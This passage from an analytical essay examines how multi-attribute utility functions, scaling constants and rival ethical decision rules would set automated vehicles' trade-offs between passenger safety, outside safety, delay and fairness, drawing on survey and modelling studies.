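As a result, the constant for trip time can, oddly, change the taxi's choice even when both actions arrive on time. Suppose two officials both answer 0.45 for inside safety and 0.45 for outside safety, but one answers 0.2 for trip time and the other 0.05. The first official's constants sum to 1.1, so her taxi brakes, while the second's sum to 0.95, so his taxi overtakes.

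### What the sign of K means morally

A negative $K$ expresses a wish to avoid joint harm. There are good reasons to want this, since a crash that injures several people can overwhelm the nearest ambulance crew, and an unhurt passenger can call for help. A positive $K$ expresses a preference for people to share the same fate. Someone might prefer this because they find it unfair for a taxi's passenger to be unhurt in a crash that injures a cyclist, or because they care most about increasing the chance that nobody is hurt, which is 98% under A and 96% under B.

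One can also reasonably reject both views. If a person's pain matters equally regardless of who else is suffering, then accepting more injuries to keep them apart or together is a mistake. This is the additive position, which favours the action with the lower expected harm.

The formula makes these views harder to express than they should be, because the same $K$ also governs trip time. With the first set of constants, being an hour late reduces utility by 0.09 when nobody is hurt and by 0.20 when both people are. An official who chooses this set to avoid joint harm must therefore accept that lateness matters more than twice as much when both people are hurt. With the third set, the same delay reduces utility by 0.24 when nobody is hurt and by 0.10 when both people are. This is probably closer to what most people think about delay, but an official who chooses this set must also accept a preference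 for joint harm.

Many people would presumably want injuries not to coincide, and want lateness to matter less once someone is hurt. Nesting the two safety attributes would allow for both preferences. This requires eliciting only one more constant, which seems well worth doing for a vehicle.

### Fair risks and catastrophes

The conflict between avoiding joint harm and sharing the same fate has a close parallel in the study of public hazards such as power plants. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney proved that if a utility function over the number of deaths reflects a preference for balancing risks evenly between individuals, other things being equal, it must be *risk prone*, meaning that it ranks a gamble on the number of deaths above the average number for certain. He also defined an aversion to catastrophes and showed that it conflicts with this kind of equity.

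Two people are enough to see why. Suppose their risks are independent and add up to 20%.

| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 20% risk, the other none | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Each person has a 10% risk | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |

Dividing the risk equally makes both no deaths and two deaths more likely. Anyone who prefers the equal division, and judges only by the number of deaths, must think that an extra 1% chance of no deaths and an extra 1% chance of two are together better than an extra 2% chance of exactly one. They must then also prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death. A person who is averse to catastrophes prefers the one certain death. No utility function over the number of deaths can satisfy both the preference for equal risk and the aversion to catastrophes, though many people would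 probably endorse both principles if they heard them separately.

*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, a follow-up note in the same journal, reports how people choose when the two principles conflict. Respondents chose between the certain death of one unidentified person among $N$ and an independent $1/N$ risk of death for each of them. For a large group, the independent risks give about a 37% chance of no deaths, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. Most respondents were catastrophe averse, at least for the kind of choice in the study. If the same is true of injuries on the road, most people's $K$ between inside and outside safety would be negative.

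If the official cared equally about the passenger and the person outside, the choice would be between action A, which injures either nobody or both people, and B, which never injures more than one. Keeney's preference for equity therefore corresponds to a positive $K$ and favours A, while aversion to catastrophes corresponds to a negative $K$ and favours B.

But the passenger and the person outside each face a 2% risk under both actions, so neither action shares the risk more fairly. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* distinguishes *ex ante* equity, which is how evenly people share the risk beforehand, from *ex post* equity, which is how evenly they share the harm afterwards. Actions A and B have the same ex ante equity, but A is more equal ex post because either both people are hurt or neither is.

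A positive $K$ doesn't guarantee ex ante equity. For example, action C has a 4% chance of hurting only the passenger and poses no risk to anyone outside. With constants of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, its expected utility is 0.978, the same as B's, although the passenger bears all the risk. Keeney's result depends on the risks being independent, so that dividing them changes how many people are likely to die. In B and C at most one person is hurt, and dividing the risk changes only who that person might be. An official who cares how risk is divided needs to include exposure to risk as a separate attribute, as in the earlier comparison of one cyclist with ten people. The utility model in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* includes both kinds of equity as well as loss of life.

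Adding fairness conditions can also make the set inconsistent. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, analysed six equity axioms for a society of two people, either of whom may live or die, and identified which are compatible.

Another kind of fairness concerns who benefits. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* observes that a small group often bears the risk of a large project while a different group benefits. Similarly, when a taxi overtakes a cyclist, the passenger gains time and the cyclist gains nothing. The official can allow for this by giving outside safety a higher constant than inside safety, as she did with 0.6 and 0.5, but the sign of $K$ is unrelated to this kind of fairness.

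### Why a weight means nothing without a range

Each scaling constant reflects the difference between an attribute's worst and best levels, so it depends on which levels the analyst chose. Suppose the official repeats the interview with the same preferences, but the longest delay is now 20 minutes instead of an hour. A 20-minute delay scored 0.8 before, so the new range covers only the top fifth of the old curve. Her constants change as follows.

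| Worst trip time | Inside safety | Outside safety | Trip time | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour late | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| 20 minutes late | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.05 | −0.58 |

The constant for trip time has fallen by three quarters, but both sets of constants produce the same choice in every case where the delay is at most 20 minutes, so the fall does not mean that the official has stopped caring about punctuality. The constants for safety have changed too, although the safety ranges are the same as before. Only the sign of $K$ is safe to compare between the two sets, because changing a range never reverses it.

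It is more dangerous to keep the constants and change the range. With the original constants, the utility of arriving an hour late with nobody hurt is 0.914, and the utility of arriving on time with the passenger hurt is 0.725. The official is therefore indifferent between being an hour late for certain and being on time with a probability $p$ of hurting the passenger when

$$1-p\,(1-0.725)=0.914,$$

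which gives a $p$ of about 31%. For someone outside the taxi, the corresponding figure is 24%. A 31% chance of a week of bruises may be a tolerable price for catching a train. Now suppose an engineer copies the constants into a taxi for faster roads and extends the safety attributes until the worst level is death. The numbers look the same in the settings, but the taxi would accept a 31% chance of killing its passenger to avoid arriving an hour late.

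Constants of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 would give an even worse result, 44%, although the constant for trip time is only half as large. A regulator can't judge how much risk a vehicle will take to save time from the trip-time constant alone.

When harm means death, the constant for trip time can be calculated from the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation puts at $14.2 million. If an hour of the passenger's time is worth $20, the acceptable risk of death for saving an hour is about 1.4 in a million. With the safety constants still at 0.5 and 0.6, the constant for trip time has to be about 0.0000008, or roughly 1/240,000 of the original 0.2. No interview can measure such a small number directly, and the software that interviewed Ray stopped when it had narrowed his answer to within five percentage points.

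An analyst could break the comparison between an hour's delay and death into stages. The official might compare an hour's delay with bruises, bruises with a broken arm, and a broken arm with death, so that every question uses probabilities she can think about. The risk of death she would accept to save an hour is the product of her answers, so their errors multiply too. If each of the three answers could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of eight. Taking the rate from official values of life and time is more precise, but then the official's preferences don't determine how the taxi trades time against death.

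Measuring the constants would be easier if the ranges excluded death. McManus and Ross can limit a satellite's ranges because they discard any design that falls below the zero point. A taxi can't discard every action that could kill someone, because it would have none left.

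## Which ethical viewpoints the model can express

The official's answers set the weights and the single-attribute curves, but she may hold a moral view that no answers can convey. According to Jamson and colleagues, a model's ethics depend mainly on four settings. The objectives determine whose harms count, and the attributes determine what counts as more harm, for example more deaths or a higher risk to any one person. The functional form determines whether it matters that harms happen together. The weights, here the scaling constants, determine how much of one objective the vehicle will give up for another. Jamson and colleagues don't list the single-attribute curves separately, although changing a curve can alter a decision as much as changing a weight.

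### Three ethical profiles

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of an automated taxi carrying one passenger. If the taxi brakes gently, it hits the cyclist, who is then in pain for six days. If it brakes hard, it stops in time, but the passenger is in pain for five days. Moderate braking leaves each of them in pain for three days. The table gives the utility of each action under three ethical profiles. The numbers are invented, the utility function is additive, and the worst level for each person is ten days of pain.

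| Braking | Passenger's pain | Cyclist's pain | Equal concern | Passenger first | Extra concern for the worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0 days | 6 days | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Moderate | 3 days | 3 days | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Hard | 5 days | 0 days | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.875 |

The model represents equal concern with two scaling constants of 0.5 and straight-line curves. The taxi then brakes hard, because five days of pain in total is less than six. Putting the passenger first changes only the constants, to 0.9 and 0.1, and the taxi brakes gently. Giving extra weight to the worse off keeps the constants equal but changes the curves. The score for $d$ days of pain becomes $1-(d/10)^2$, so a person's tenth day of pain lowers the score 19 times as much as the first, and the taxi brakes moderately.

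With constants of 0.9 for passenger safety and 0.1 for outside safety, one day of pain for the passenger counts as much as nine for the cyclist. Removing outside safety from the objectives would favour the passenger even more, since harm to the cyclist would then not count at all. Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a knob, proposed by Contissa and colleagues, that lets a passenger choose between altruistic, impartial and egoistic driving. In the multi-attribute model, such a knob would adjust the ratio of the two safety constants. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues object that a very egoistic setting could endanger pedestrians to spare the passenger a slight risk. At a ratio of nine to one, the taxi would accept an 8% risk of hurting the cyclist to remove a 1% risk of hurting the passenger equally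 badly.

Ríos Insua and Naveiro describe giving equal weights to the safety of the vehicle's passengers and of people in other vehicles as an egalitarian perspective. But equal weights give each person equal concern only if both attributes have the same range. Suppose an automated taxi carries at most two people, while a crash could injure up to ten people in other vehicles. With weights of 0.5 and linear utility functions, each injury inside the taxi lowers utility by 0.25 and each injury outside by 0.05. Counting everyone equally would require weights of about 0.17 for those inside and 0.83 for those outside. In this example, a regulator who required equal weights would get vehicles that count an injury to a passenger five times as much as an injury to someone outside. Many philosophers would also call equal weighting impartial, and reserve "egalitarian" for views that object to inequality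 itself.

The profile for the worse off has a different ambiguity. An official could choose the same curve because she dislikes gambling with anyone's pain, even if she has no special concern for people who suffer more. On this curve, five days of pain for certain score 0.75, while an even chance of ten days or none has an expected score of 0.5. Someone who dislikes that gamble but thinks a day of pain matters equally whoever suffers it can't express those two attitudes separately, because the curve governs both. If "worse off" instead means people who are vulnerable before anything happens, such as cyclists, the analyst would need to add a separate attribute for harm to vulnerable road users rather than change the curve.

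A stricter view considers only the person in the worst position. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues summarise an algorithm by Leben, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, that estimates each person's probability of surviving each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest. If the same rule is applied to days of pain, ten people in pain for 2.9 days each is a better outcome than one person in pain for 3 days. The squared curve ranks these outcomes the other way round, and its exponent would have to rise from 2 to 68 to agree with Leben's rule. With more people it would have to rise further, so a function that adds up individual scores can approach Leben's rule but can't match it in every case.

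### Judging by consequences

Ríos Insua and Naveiro also write that a multiplicative utility function typically corresponds to a teleological ethics, which judges actions by what they bring about. This is true of any utility function over outcomes, because it ranks actions by the outcomes they may lead to, whether it multiplies, adds or just lists a score for every outcome. If the official changed her constants so that they summed to 1, whether injuries coincide would no longer affect how the taxi's software ranks actions, but the software would still rank them by their outcomes.

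The attributes used to describe an outcome matter more than the formula that combines them. Suppose two manoeuvres both end with one bruised cyclist and no delay, but in one the vehicle crosses a solid line. If the only attributes are injuries and delay, every utility function gives the two manoeuvres the same score. If lawfulness is also an attribute, their scores can differ, and the vehicle can respond to how a result came about. Keeney's claim that decision analysis can accommodate duty-based views presumably depends on attributes of this kind. A stakeholder who cares about duties should therefore examine the objectives and attributes before the formula.

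### Absolute prohibitions

Someone may hold that a vehicle must never steer into a bystander on the pavement, whatever the benefit. Suppose the analyst gives this duty its own attribute in an additive function, with a scaling constant of 0.999, which leaves 0.001 for everything else. An action that certainly respects the duty but does as badly as possible on everything else has a utility of 0.999. An action that does as well as possible on everything else but has a probability $p$ of breaking the duty has an expected utility of $1-0.999p$. The vehicle takes the second action whenever $p$ is below about one in a thousand. Raising the constant to 0.999999 lowers this limit to about one in a million. The limit reaches zero only when the constant is 1, which leaves no weight for anything else.

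This follows from the continuity axiom, which applies to large penalties too. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) added an optional prohibition to a simulated driver's reward, subtracting 100 points if the vehicle swerves and hits a pedestrian. They intended the penalty to be large enough that the software would never select such an action, whatever the other weights. But if each injured person subtracts one point, the penalty is equivalent to 100 injuries. A planner that works with probabilities would then accept a chance of just under 1% of swerving into someone to prevent one certain injury. The problem doesn't arise in their scenarios, which specify the number of casualties on each path and don't include probabilities.

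A defender of expected utility can answer that nobody follows an absolute prohibition on risk, because every car trip has some chance of killing a bystander. This is a good answer to a prohibition on results, but a weaker one to a prohibition on acts, such as deliberately steering onto the pavement, because a vehicle can avoid planning such an act altogether.

Hard constraints suit this kind of prohibition. Ethical Valence Theory, a rival design based on road users' competing claims to safety, includes some. The version in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) first removes actions that break the traffic code or endanger people who had no part in creating the danger, for example by driving on the pavement. A regulator can read a list of such rules more easily than a list of scaling constants.

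Constraints become a problem when they refer to a risk, because the length of a planning step can then decide what is permissible. If the limit is one in a million per manoeuvre, a lane change with a risk of 1.6 in a million is forbidden. But software that replans halfway through might treat the same lane change as two manoeuvres, each with a risk of 0.8 in a million, and allow both. Someone also has to choose the limit, and that choice trades safety off against everything else, much like the choice of a weight.

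Constraints can also conflict so that no action is permitted. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, a paper on practical wisdom in driving, says that utilitarian designs have the advantage of avoiding a standstill when duties conflict, and that even moral philosophers find it hard to list the rules. The treatment of traffic law, for example, changed between versions of Ethical Valence Theory. In the 2020 version, presented by Evans, de Moura and colleagues in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, avoiding harm to people took precedence over traffic law. By 2023, one of their decision rules treated the law as a hard constraint, on the grounds that someone harmed by an illegal manoeuvre could call it unfair.

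Another reply is a *strict priority ordering*, which compares actions on the most important attribute and considers the next one only if there is a tie. It never trades a risk of death for convenience. But estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so convenience would almost never count, and the vehicle would stay behind the slow cyclist indefinitely. Treating small differences as ties seems an obvious repair, until there are three options:

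| Action | Risk of death, per million | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 1.0 | 60 seconds |
| Pass at the next gap | 1.8 | 30 seconds |
| Pass now | 2.6 | None |

If differences in risk of less than one in a million count as ties, passing at the next gap is better than waiting, and passing now is better than passing at the next gap. But waiting is better than passing now, because their risks differ by 1.6 in a million. These preferences are circular, which violates transitivity and leaves the vehicle with no best action.

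The remaining reply is to restate the duty as a consequence by counting each breach as a bad outcome. Breaches are easy to add to the vehicle tree as an attribute, and doing so resembles the approach of Gros and colleagues, who build on an expanded utilitarianism with a set of moral attributes. Because the attribute has a finite weight, it can represent a serious duty that a large enough benefit outweighs, but not an absolute duty. Most people may believe in the first kind of duty anyway.

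Counting breaches also changes what the duty requires. Suppose a taxi with failing brakes can mount the pavement now, or continue downhill and probably have to mount it twice. An attribute that counts breaches favours mounting it now. Someone who thinks each breach is forbidden would reject that reasoning, just as they would refuse to break one promise to keep two others. The analyst could count only breaches in the current manoeuvre, but then the model would not favour avoiding situations where the vehicle will have to breach the duty later.

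### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that expected utility doesn't account for fairness in how a victim or a beneficiary is chosen. If hurting either of two cyclists has the same utility, as in the earlier example, tossing a coin to choose between them has that utility too, so the theory can't count the toss as better than picking one.

Expected utility does allow a coin toss to break ties, and Leben's algorithm picks at random between tied manoeuvres. But exact ties are as rare here as in a strict priority ordering. Suppose hurting the first cyclist has a utility of 0.600 and hurting the second has 0.601, perhaps because she is wearing a thicker jacket. Tossing a coin between them has an expected utility of 0.6005, so the vehicle always hits the second cyclist, because of a difference too small for anyone to care about.

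The philosopher John Broome replied that a complete description of an outcome includes whether the person had a fair chance, much like the earlier attribute for exposure to risk. Suppose a fair chance adds 0.01 to the utility. The coin flip then has an expected utility of 0.6105, the highest of the options. It would remain the best option as long as the utilities of the two injuries differed by less than 0.02.

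This move could make any preference fit the axioms, since someone who violates the independence axiom on a whim could also claim that the outcomes were different. Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if there is a good reason to prefer one to the other, and fairness is a good reason while a whim isn't. This seems right, but it means we have to make a moral judgement before we can say whether the official's preferences satisfy the axioms.

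Using exposure to risk as an attribute also makes the interview awkward. To score "hurt after facing a 50% risk", the analyst asks the official to compare it with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Varying the lottery's probabilities also varies the cyclist's risk, which then no longer matches the 50% in the description. The theorem also assumes that the official can compare outcomes that are certain to happen, but nobody who is certain to be hurt faces a 50% risk. She can try to imagine this, but her answers would be hard to trust, as with other impossible outcomes.

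A vehicle has a further problem because its software recalculates its decision with every new set of sensor readings. If the coin selects the second cyclist, then half a second later the software compares hitting her with tossing a coin and again ranks the toss higher. It will keep tossing until it is too late to steer. To prevent this, the software must record that both cyclists have had their chance, so that another toss has no added value.

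### Many small benefits and one death

The official US values used earlier are $14.2 million for a death and $20 for an hour of a passenger's time, so one death is as bad as 710,000 hours of delay. Suppose a software update makes a fleet of taxis pass cyclists slightly closer, which saves 15 seconds per trip but kills one additional cyclist in every 200 million trips. Over those trips, the update saves about 833,000 hours. That is more than 710,000, so the update passes the test.

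Many people would find this wrong, because the update saves each passenger at most 15 seconds a trip but causes a cyclist's death. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a theory, contractualism, in which people's objections to a principle count one at a time, so many trivial complaints never add up to a serious one. Evans and colleagues adopt that restriction in Ethical Valence Theory.

The usual reply is that the fleet adds a risk of 1 in 200 million to each trip, rather than sacrificing an identified cyclist to save passengers time. People probably accept larger risks to save 15 seconds, for example when they cross a road away from the lights. This is persuasive when the people who face the risk also save the time. Here the passengers save the time but the cyclists face the risk, so a cyclist who never uses taxis has no reason to accept the exchange.

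A scaling constant doesn't prevent such totals, because it limits how much an attribute can count within each decision, while deaths accumulate across decisions. With the constants calculated earlier for potentially fatal crashes, avoiding an hour's delay comes nowhere near justifying a certain death on a single trip, but it does justify a 1.4 in a million risk of one. If the taxis take that risk on 710,000 trips to save an hour each time, they will kill one person on average. Ignoring very short delays wouldn't help either, because 240 delays of 15 seconds add up to an hour for the same commuter.

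One compromise, a version of which the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defended in 2014, is to add up only harms that are serious enough compared with the gravest harm at stake. On this view, a large number of broken arms might outweigh a death, but no number of short delays could. The multi-attribute model can't represent this view because its exchange rates between harms can be multiplied together, which is also why the staged interview in the previous section works. Suppose the official says that one death is as bad as 1,000 broken arms, one broken arm is as bad as 100 cases of bruising, and one case of bruising is as bad as seven hours of delay. Under expected utility with additive harms, one death is then as bad as 700,000 hours of delay, even if she rejects that comparison when asked about it directly. To avoid this conclusion, she has to say at some stage that no number of the lesser harms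 is as bad as the greater one, which brings back the problem of strict priority.

### How rival designs decide

Ethical Valence Theory avoids some of these problems by not adding up harms. Each road user has a *claim* to safety, which grows stronger with the severity of their likely injury, and a *valence*, a rank meant to reflect whom the public would want to protect. The vehicle uses a *moral profile* to choose whom to protect. Under *risk-averse altruism*, it protects the road user with the highest valence unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under *threshold egoism*, it protects its passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

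Evans and colleagues test the profiles on a vehicle with three occupants that must hit a wall, a young pedestrian or an oncoming car carrying two people. The table shows what the vehicle hits at two speeds. The last two rows come from adding up the paper's figures for expected harm, first with one figure per vehicle and then with one per occupant.

| Rule | At 15 m/s | At 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Pedestrian | Wall |
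| Threshold egoism | Wall | Pedestrian |
| Lowest total harm, each vehicle counted once | Wall | Wall |
| Lowest total harm, each occupant counted | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |

At the higher speed, Evans and colleagues classify all three collisions as severe. The altruistic profile then switches to protecting the passengers, and the vehicle runs over the pedestrian. The egoistic profile switches to protecting the pedestrian, and the vehicle hits the wall. A passenger who chose altruism to protect pedestrians would therefore get the reverse in a severe crash. The switch happens at a sharp threshold, which for a frontal collision is a change in velocity of 7.78 metres per second, so a slightly faster approach can change who is harmed. An additive utility function can also switch victims at a threshold, but only where the two outcomes are about equally bad.

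The last two rows show that adding up harm can also give different answers, depending on whether the analyst counts vehicles or people. Ethical Valence Theory involves some counting of people, because when it compares groups, it gives precedence to the one with more high-ranking members.

In 2023 Evans and colleagues offered three further rules. The contractarian rule reduces the largest expected harm as long as everyone else's stays below a danger threshold. The utilitarian rule minimises a weighted sum of expected harms, so it is an additive multi-attribute model with a coefficient for each person. The egalitarian rule multiplies each person's expected harm by a variance that measures disparity, then adds up the results. If this means the variance between people, the rule has a serious fault, because an action that injures everyone equally badly has zero variance and gets a perfect score,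 better than that of an action that bruises one person and leaves the rest unhurt.

Assigning valences also requires deciding which facts about people a vehicle may use. In the example ranking, young pedestrians come first and adults in vehicles come last. In 2017 the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving prohibited "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this prohibition would rule out most valences, though perhaps not distinctions between types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians.

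The multi-attribute vehicle tree appears to comply with the Commission's rule, because it distinguishes people only by whether they are inside or outside the vehicle. But the software also has to predict injuries, and older people are more likely to die in the same collision. If the prediction model uses age, the vehicle will give more protection to an 80-year-old than to a 30-year-old, even though age is not in the objectives or the weights. If the model ignores age, its estimates of deaths will be less accurate. A regulator enforcing the rule would therefore have to inspect the prediction model as well as the utility function. Helmets cause a similar problem that the rule probably doesn't cover. Evans and colleagues cite Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that minimises harm by hitting a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without.

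The planner in Geisslinger and colleagues' *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* is closer to the multi-attribute model. It adds up weighted penalties for total risk, inequality in risk and the risk to the worst-off person, and sets a maximum acceptable risk. The maximum works like a hard constraint, with the same difficulty about who chooses it. Fairness is easier to include than in an expected-utility model because the planner scores the distribution of risk directly and doesn't have to describe an injury as the result of a fair or unfair chance. However, scoring the distribution directly means that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem no longer supports the method. Many small risks can still outweigh a large one if the weight on total risk is high enough.

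The Agent-Deed-Consequences model starts from how people judge drivers. It combines the driver's character and intentions, which matter most in virtue ethics, with rule compliance and results. In the 2025 version, *Moral Complexity in Traffic* by Cecchini and Dubljevic translates these into driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk, and suggests separate ethical settings for each. Driving style and rule compliance are among the gaps already noted in the vehicle tree.

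Dividing moral judgement into three parts doesn't settle how to combine them. *Morality on the road*, a 2025 test of the model, notes that judgements are clear when all three parts agree, as with a careful ambulance driver whose patient recovers, and harder when they conflict. Someone still has to decide whether a fairer distribution of risk can outweigh a broken rule. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the driver's character affected people's judgements more strongly and consistently than rule-breaking or collisions. This is a problem for any model that describes only what happens, because a vehicle has a driving style but no intentions for people to judge.

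Mbrice and colleagues tried instead to train a simulated driver to follow a named ethical theory. Their software takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, and either stays on course, swerves left or swerves right. In the utilitarian version, the correct action is the one that injures the fewest pedestrians. In the Kantian version, it is always to stay on course, however many people are on each path. Mbrice and colleagues rightly treat the Kantian version only as a check that the training works, since a driver could be correct every time without using any information about the road.

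The optional penalty of 100 points is a more serious attempt at Kantian ethics, but it depends on a doubtful reading of Kant. Mbrice and colleagues describe swerving into a pedestrian to save others as using that person as a means. Using someone as a means normally requires a plan that depends on them. A vehicle that swerves away from five people and hits a sixth doesn't need the sixth person to be there, and the swerve would work better if the lane were empty. There may be a duty not to swerve, but this argument doesn't establish it.

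Mbrice and colleagues then trained the utilitarian version partly on the moral preferences of two human raters. It chose the correct action in only 42.5% of the test scenarios, compared with a peak of 90.3% without the raters. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over reducing casualties and that the software learned to do the same. But the software never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although that was correct in half of them. A preference for self-sacrifice wouldn't favour one side of the road, so a fault in the training seems at least as likely.

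## Deciding whose preferences set the weights

Each set of weights so far came from one stakeholder, usually an official answering an analyst's questions. An automated vehicle's decisions affect several stakeholders, who wouldn't choose the same weights. A passenger may want a high scaling constant for inside safety, a cyclist one for outside safety, and a manufacturer one for its reputation, while a regulator may care about total casualties. The vehicle needs a single utility function, so someone has to choose between these preferences or combine them.

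### The same person as citizen and as buyer

A person can hold conflicting preferences about the weights. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about vehicles that must kill either pedestrians or their own passengers. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

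Their answers changed when they were asked what they would buy. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying a vehicle that protects its passengers whatever the harm to others was 50, compared with 19 for a vehicle that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to minimise casualties. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave the algorithm that kills its own passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's vehicles, but 33 as one to buy.

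This is a social dilemma because each person benefits from other people's restraint but has a reason not to show it themselves. Regulation is the usual remedy, but average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The median likelihood of buying was also lower for a regulated vehicle (21) than for an unregulated one (59). Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

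Rough arithmetic supports them. They cite an estimate that automated vehicles could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. Suppose deaths fall by the same 90%, and that a sacrifice rule would prevent one in a hundred of the remaining deaths, which is probably generous. For every 100 people who die in human-driven traffic, automated vehicles would then kill 10 without the rule and 9.9 with it. The rule would increase total deaths if it deterred more than about one buyer in 900.

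These surveys date from 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap might not persist. Their scenarios also involved certain deaths, whereas a scaling constant mostly governs small risks on ordinary trips. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, an impartial planner took on modest extra risk, which buyers may well find easier to accept than a vehicle that would kill their family.

Later work treats the conflict as unresolved. According to *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, people are likely to want their own vehicle to be more self-serving than they advocate for vehicles in general. The researchers tried behavioural interventions to narrow this gap, but describe the evidence as preliminary. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* contrasts buyers' preference for vehicles that protect their passengers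 with the Moral Machine results, in which most people wanted to save the most lives even if passengers died.

An analyst who asks someone to weigh inside safety against outside safety therefore has to specify the role in which that person is answering. The same person can sincerely give one pair of scaling constants when asked "How should all vehicles drive?" and a different pair when asked "How should your own vehicle drive?" A regulator writing a rule for everyone has reason to ask the first question, while a manufacturer that sells adjustable settings will get its customers' answers to the second.

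### Estimating weights from choices

Gros and colleagues inferred weights from many people's choices instead of using interviews about lotteries. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students and 80% aged 18 to 24, and excluded two after attention checks. Only 8% travelled mainly by private car, while 36% mainly cycled and 19% mainly walked, so the sample leaned towards cyclists and pedestrians rather than car users.

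Each participant completed 24 choice tasks from a pool of 30. Each task described two actions by an automated vehicle, and the participant chose one or neither. Six attributes described each action: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the situation, the victim's age, the legality of the action, and environmental harm.

Gros and colleagues then fitted a *multinomial logit model*, which assigns each option a utility $V$ by adding up one coefficient for each attribute level. The probability that a person chooses option $j$ is

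$$P(j)=\frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_m e^{V_m}},$$

where the sum runs over all the options in the task. If one option has a utility 1 higher than another, people are about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. A computer searches for the coefficients that make the participants' actual choices most probable.

The table lists the estimated coefficients in the same order as the levels. Gros and colleagues fitted separate models for tasks with severe harm and tasks with minor or no harm.

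| Attribute | Levels | Severe-harm tasks | Minor-harm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury, death (severe tasks); none, minor injury (minor tasks) | 0.45, −0.70 | 1.09, −0.03 |
| Psychological harm | None, low, moderate, severe | Moderate −0.99, severe −1.54 | 0.02, −0.19, −0.53, −1.99 |
| Victim's responsibility | Full, partial, none, victim of outside factors | 0, −1.40, −1.89, −1.47 | −0.23, −0.34, −0.72, −0.91 |
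| Victim's age | 80 or over, 50–70, 20–49, child | 0, −0.33, −1.77, −1.30 | −0.48, −0.29, −0.63, −0.80 |
| Legality | Legal, minor, moderate, severe breach | 0, −1.71, −1.24, −1.87 | 0.02, −0.58, −0.65, −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal, low, moderate, high | 0, 0.49, −0.41, −0.60 | −0.34, −0.32, −0.54, −1.00 |

Only differences between the coefficients for levels of the same attribute are meaningful, so the positive coefficient for severe injury doesn't imply that anyone wanted injuries. That coefficient is 1.15 higher than the one for death, which means that changing a severe injury to a death lowers an action's utility by 1.15.

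Some of these differences are alarming if taken literally. In the severe-harm tasks, a minor legal breach, such as briefly entering a bus lane to avoid an obstacle, lowers utility by 1.71. An action that severely injures someone and enters the bus lane therefore scores 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26, while an otherwise identical action that kills the person and stays legal scores −0.70. A vehicle with these coefficients would choose the fatal action, even though every participant said that physical harm should always count and 21% said that legality should never count.

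The estimates are too uncertain to establish that the participants had this preference. The bus-lane coefficient alone has a standard error of 0.38, and the table implies that a minor breach is worse than a moderate one, which isn't plausible. Correlations between coefficients exceeded 0.8 in absolute value for 13 pairs in the severe-harm model and 30 pairs in the other, so the data often couldn't separate one coefficient from another. But an engineer who used the column's coefficients as a vehicle's weights would include the bus-lane result too.

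### How well the model predicts

To reduce the correlations, Gros and colleagues dropped or merged some levels, which left about 14 coefficients in each model. They tested these simpler models by fitting them to four fifths of the answers and predicting the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every fifth. Accuracy averaged 63.8%, ranging from 57.5% to 66.6%. These figures don't apply exactly to the coefficients in the table, which come from the fuller models.

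The chance baseline is 50%, because the test excluded the 3.4% of answers that chose neither action. The model therefore predicts about 14 more choices per hundred correctly than a coin flip would. A tougher comparison would be a rule that predicts the more popular action in each task. No model that gives everyone the same utilities can beat that rule on these tasks, since it can't predict both sides of a disagreement. People disagreed considerably. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

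The test was also easy because the models had probably been fitted to other people's answers to the same 30 scenarios. Each fifth of the data contained 417 or 418 answers, which suggests that Gros and colleagues divided up individual answers, not participants or scenarios. An automated vehicle, however, needs weights that predict people's judgements in situations they have never been asked about.

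### Why severe and minor harm never met

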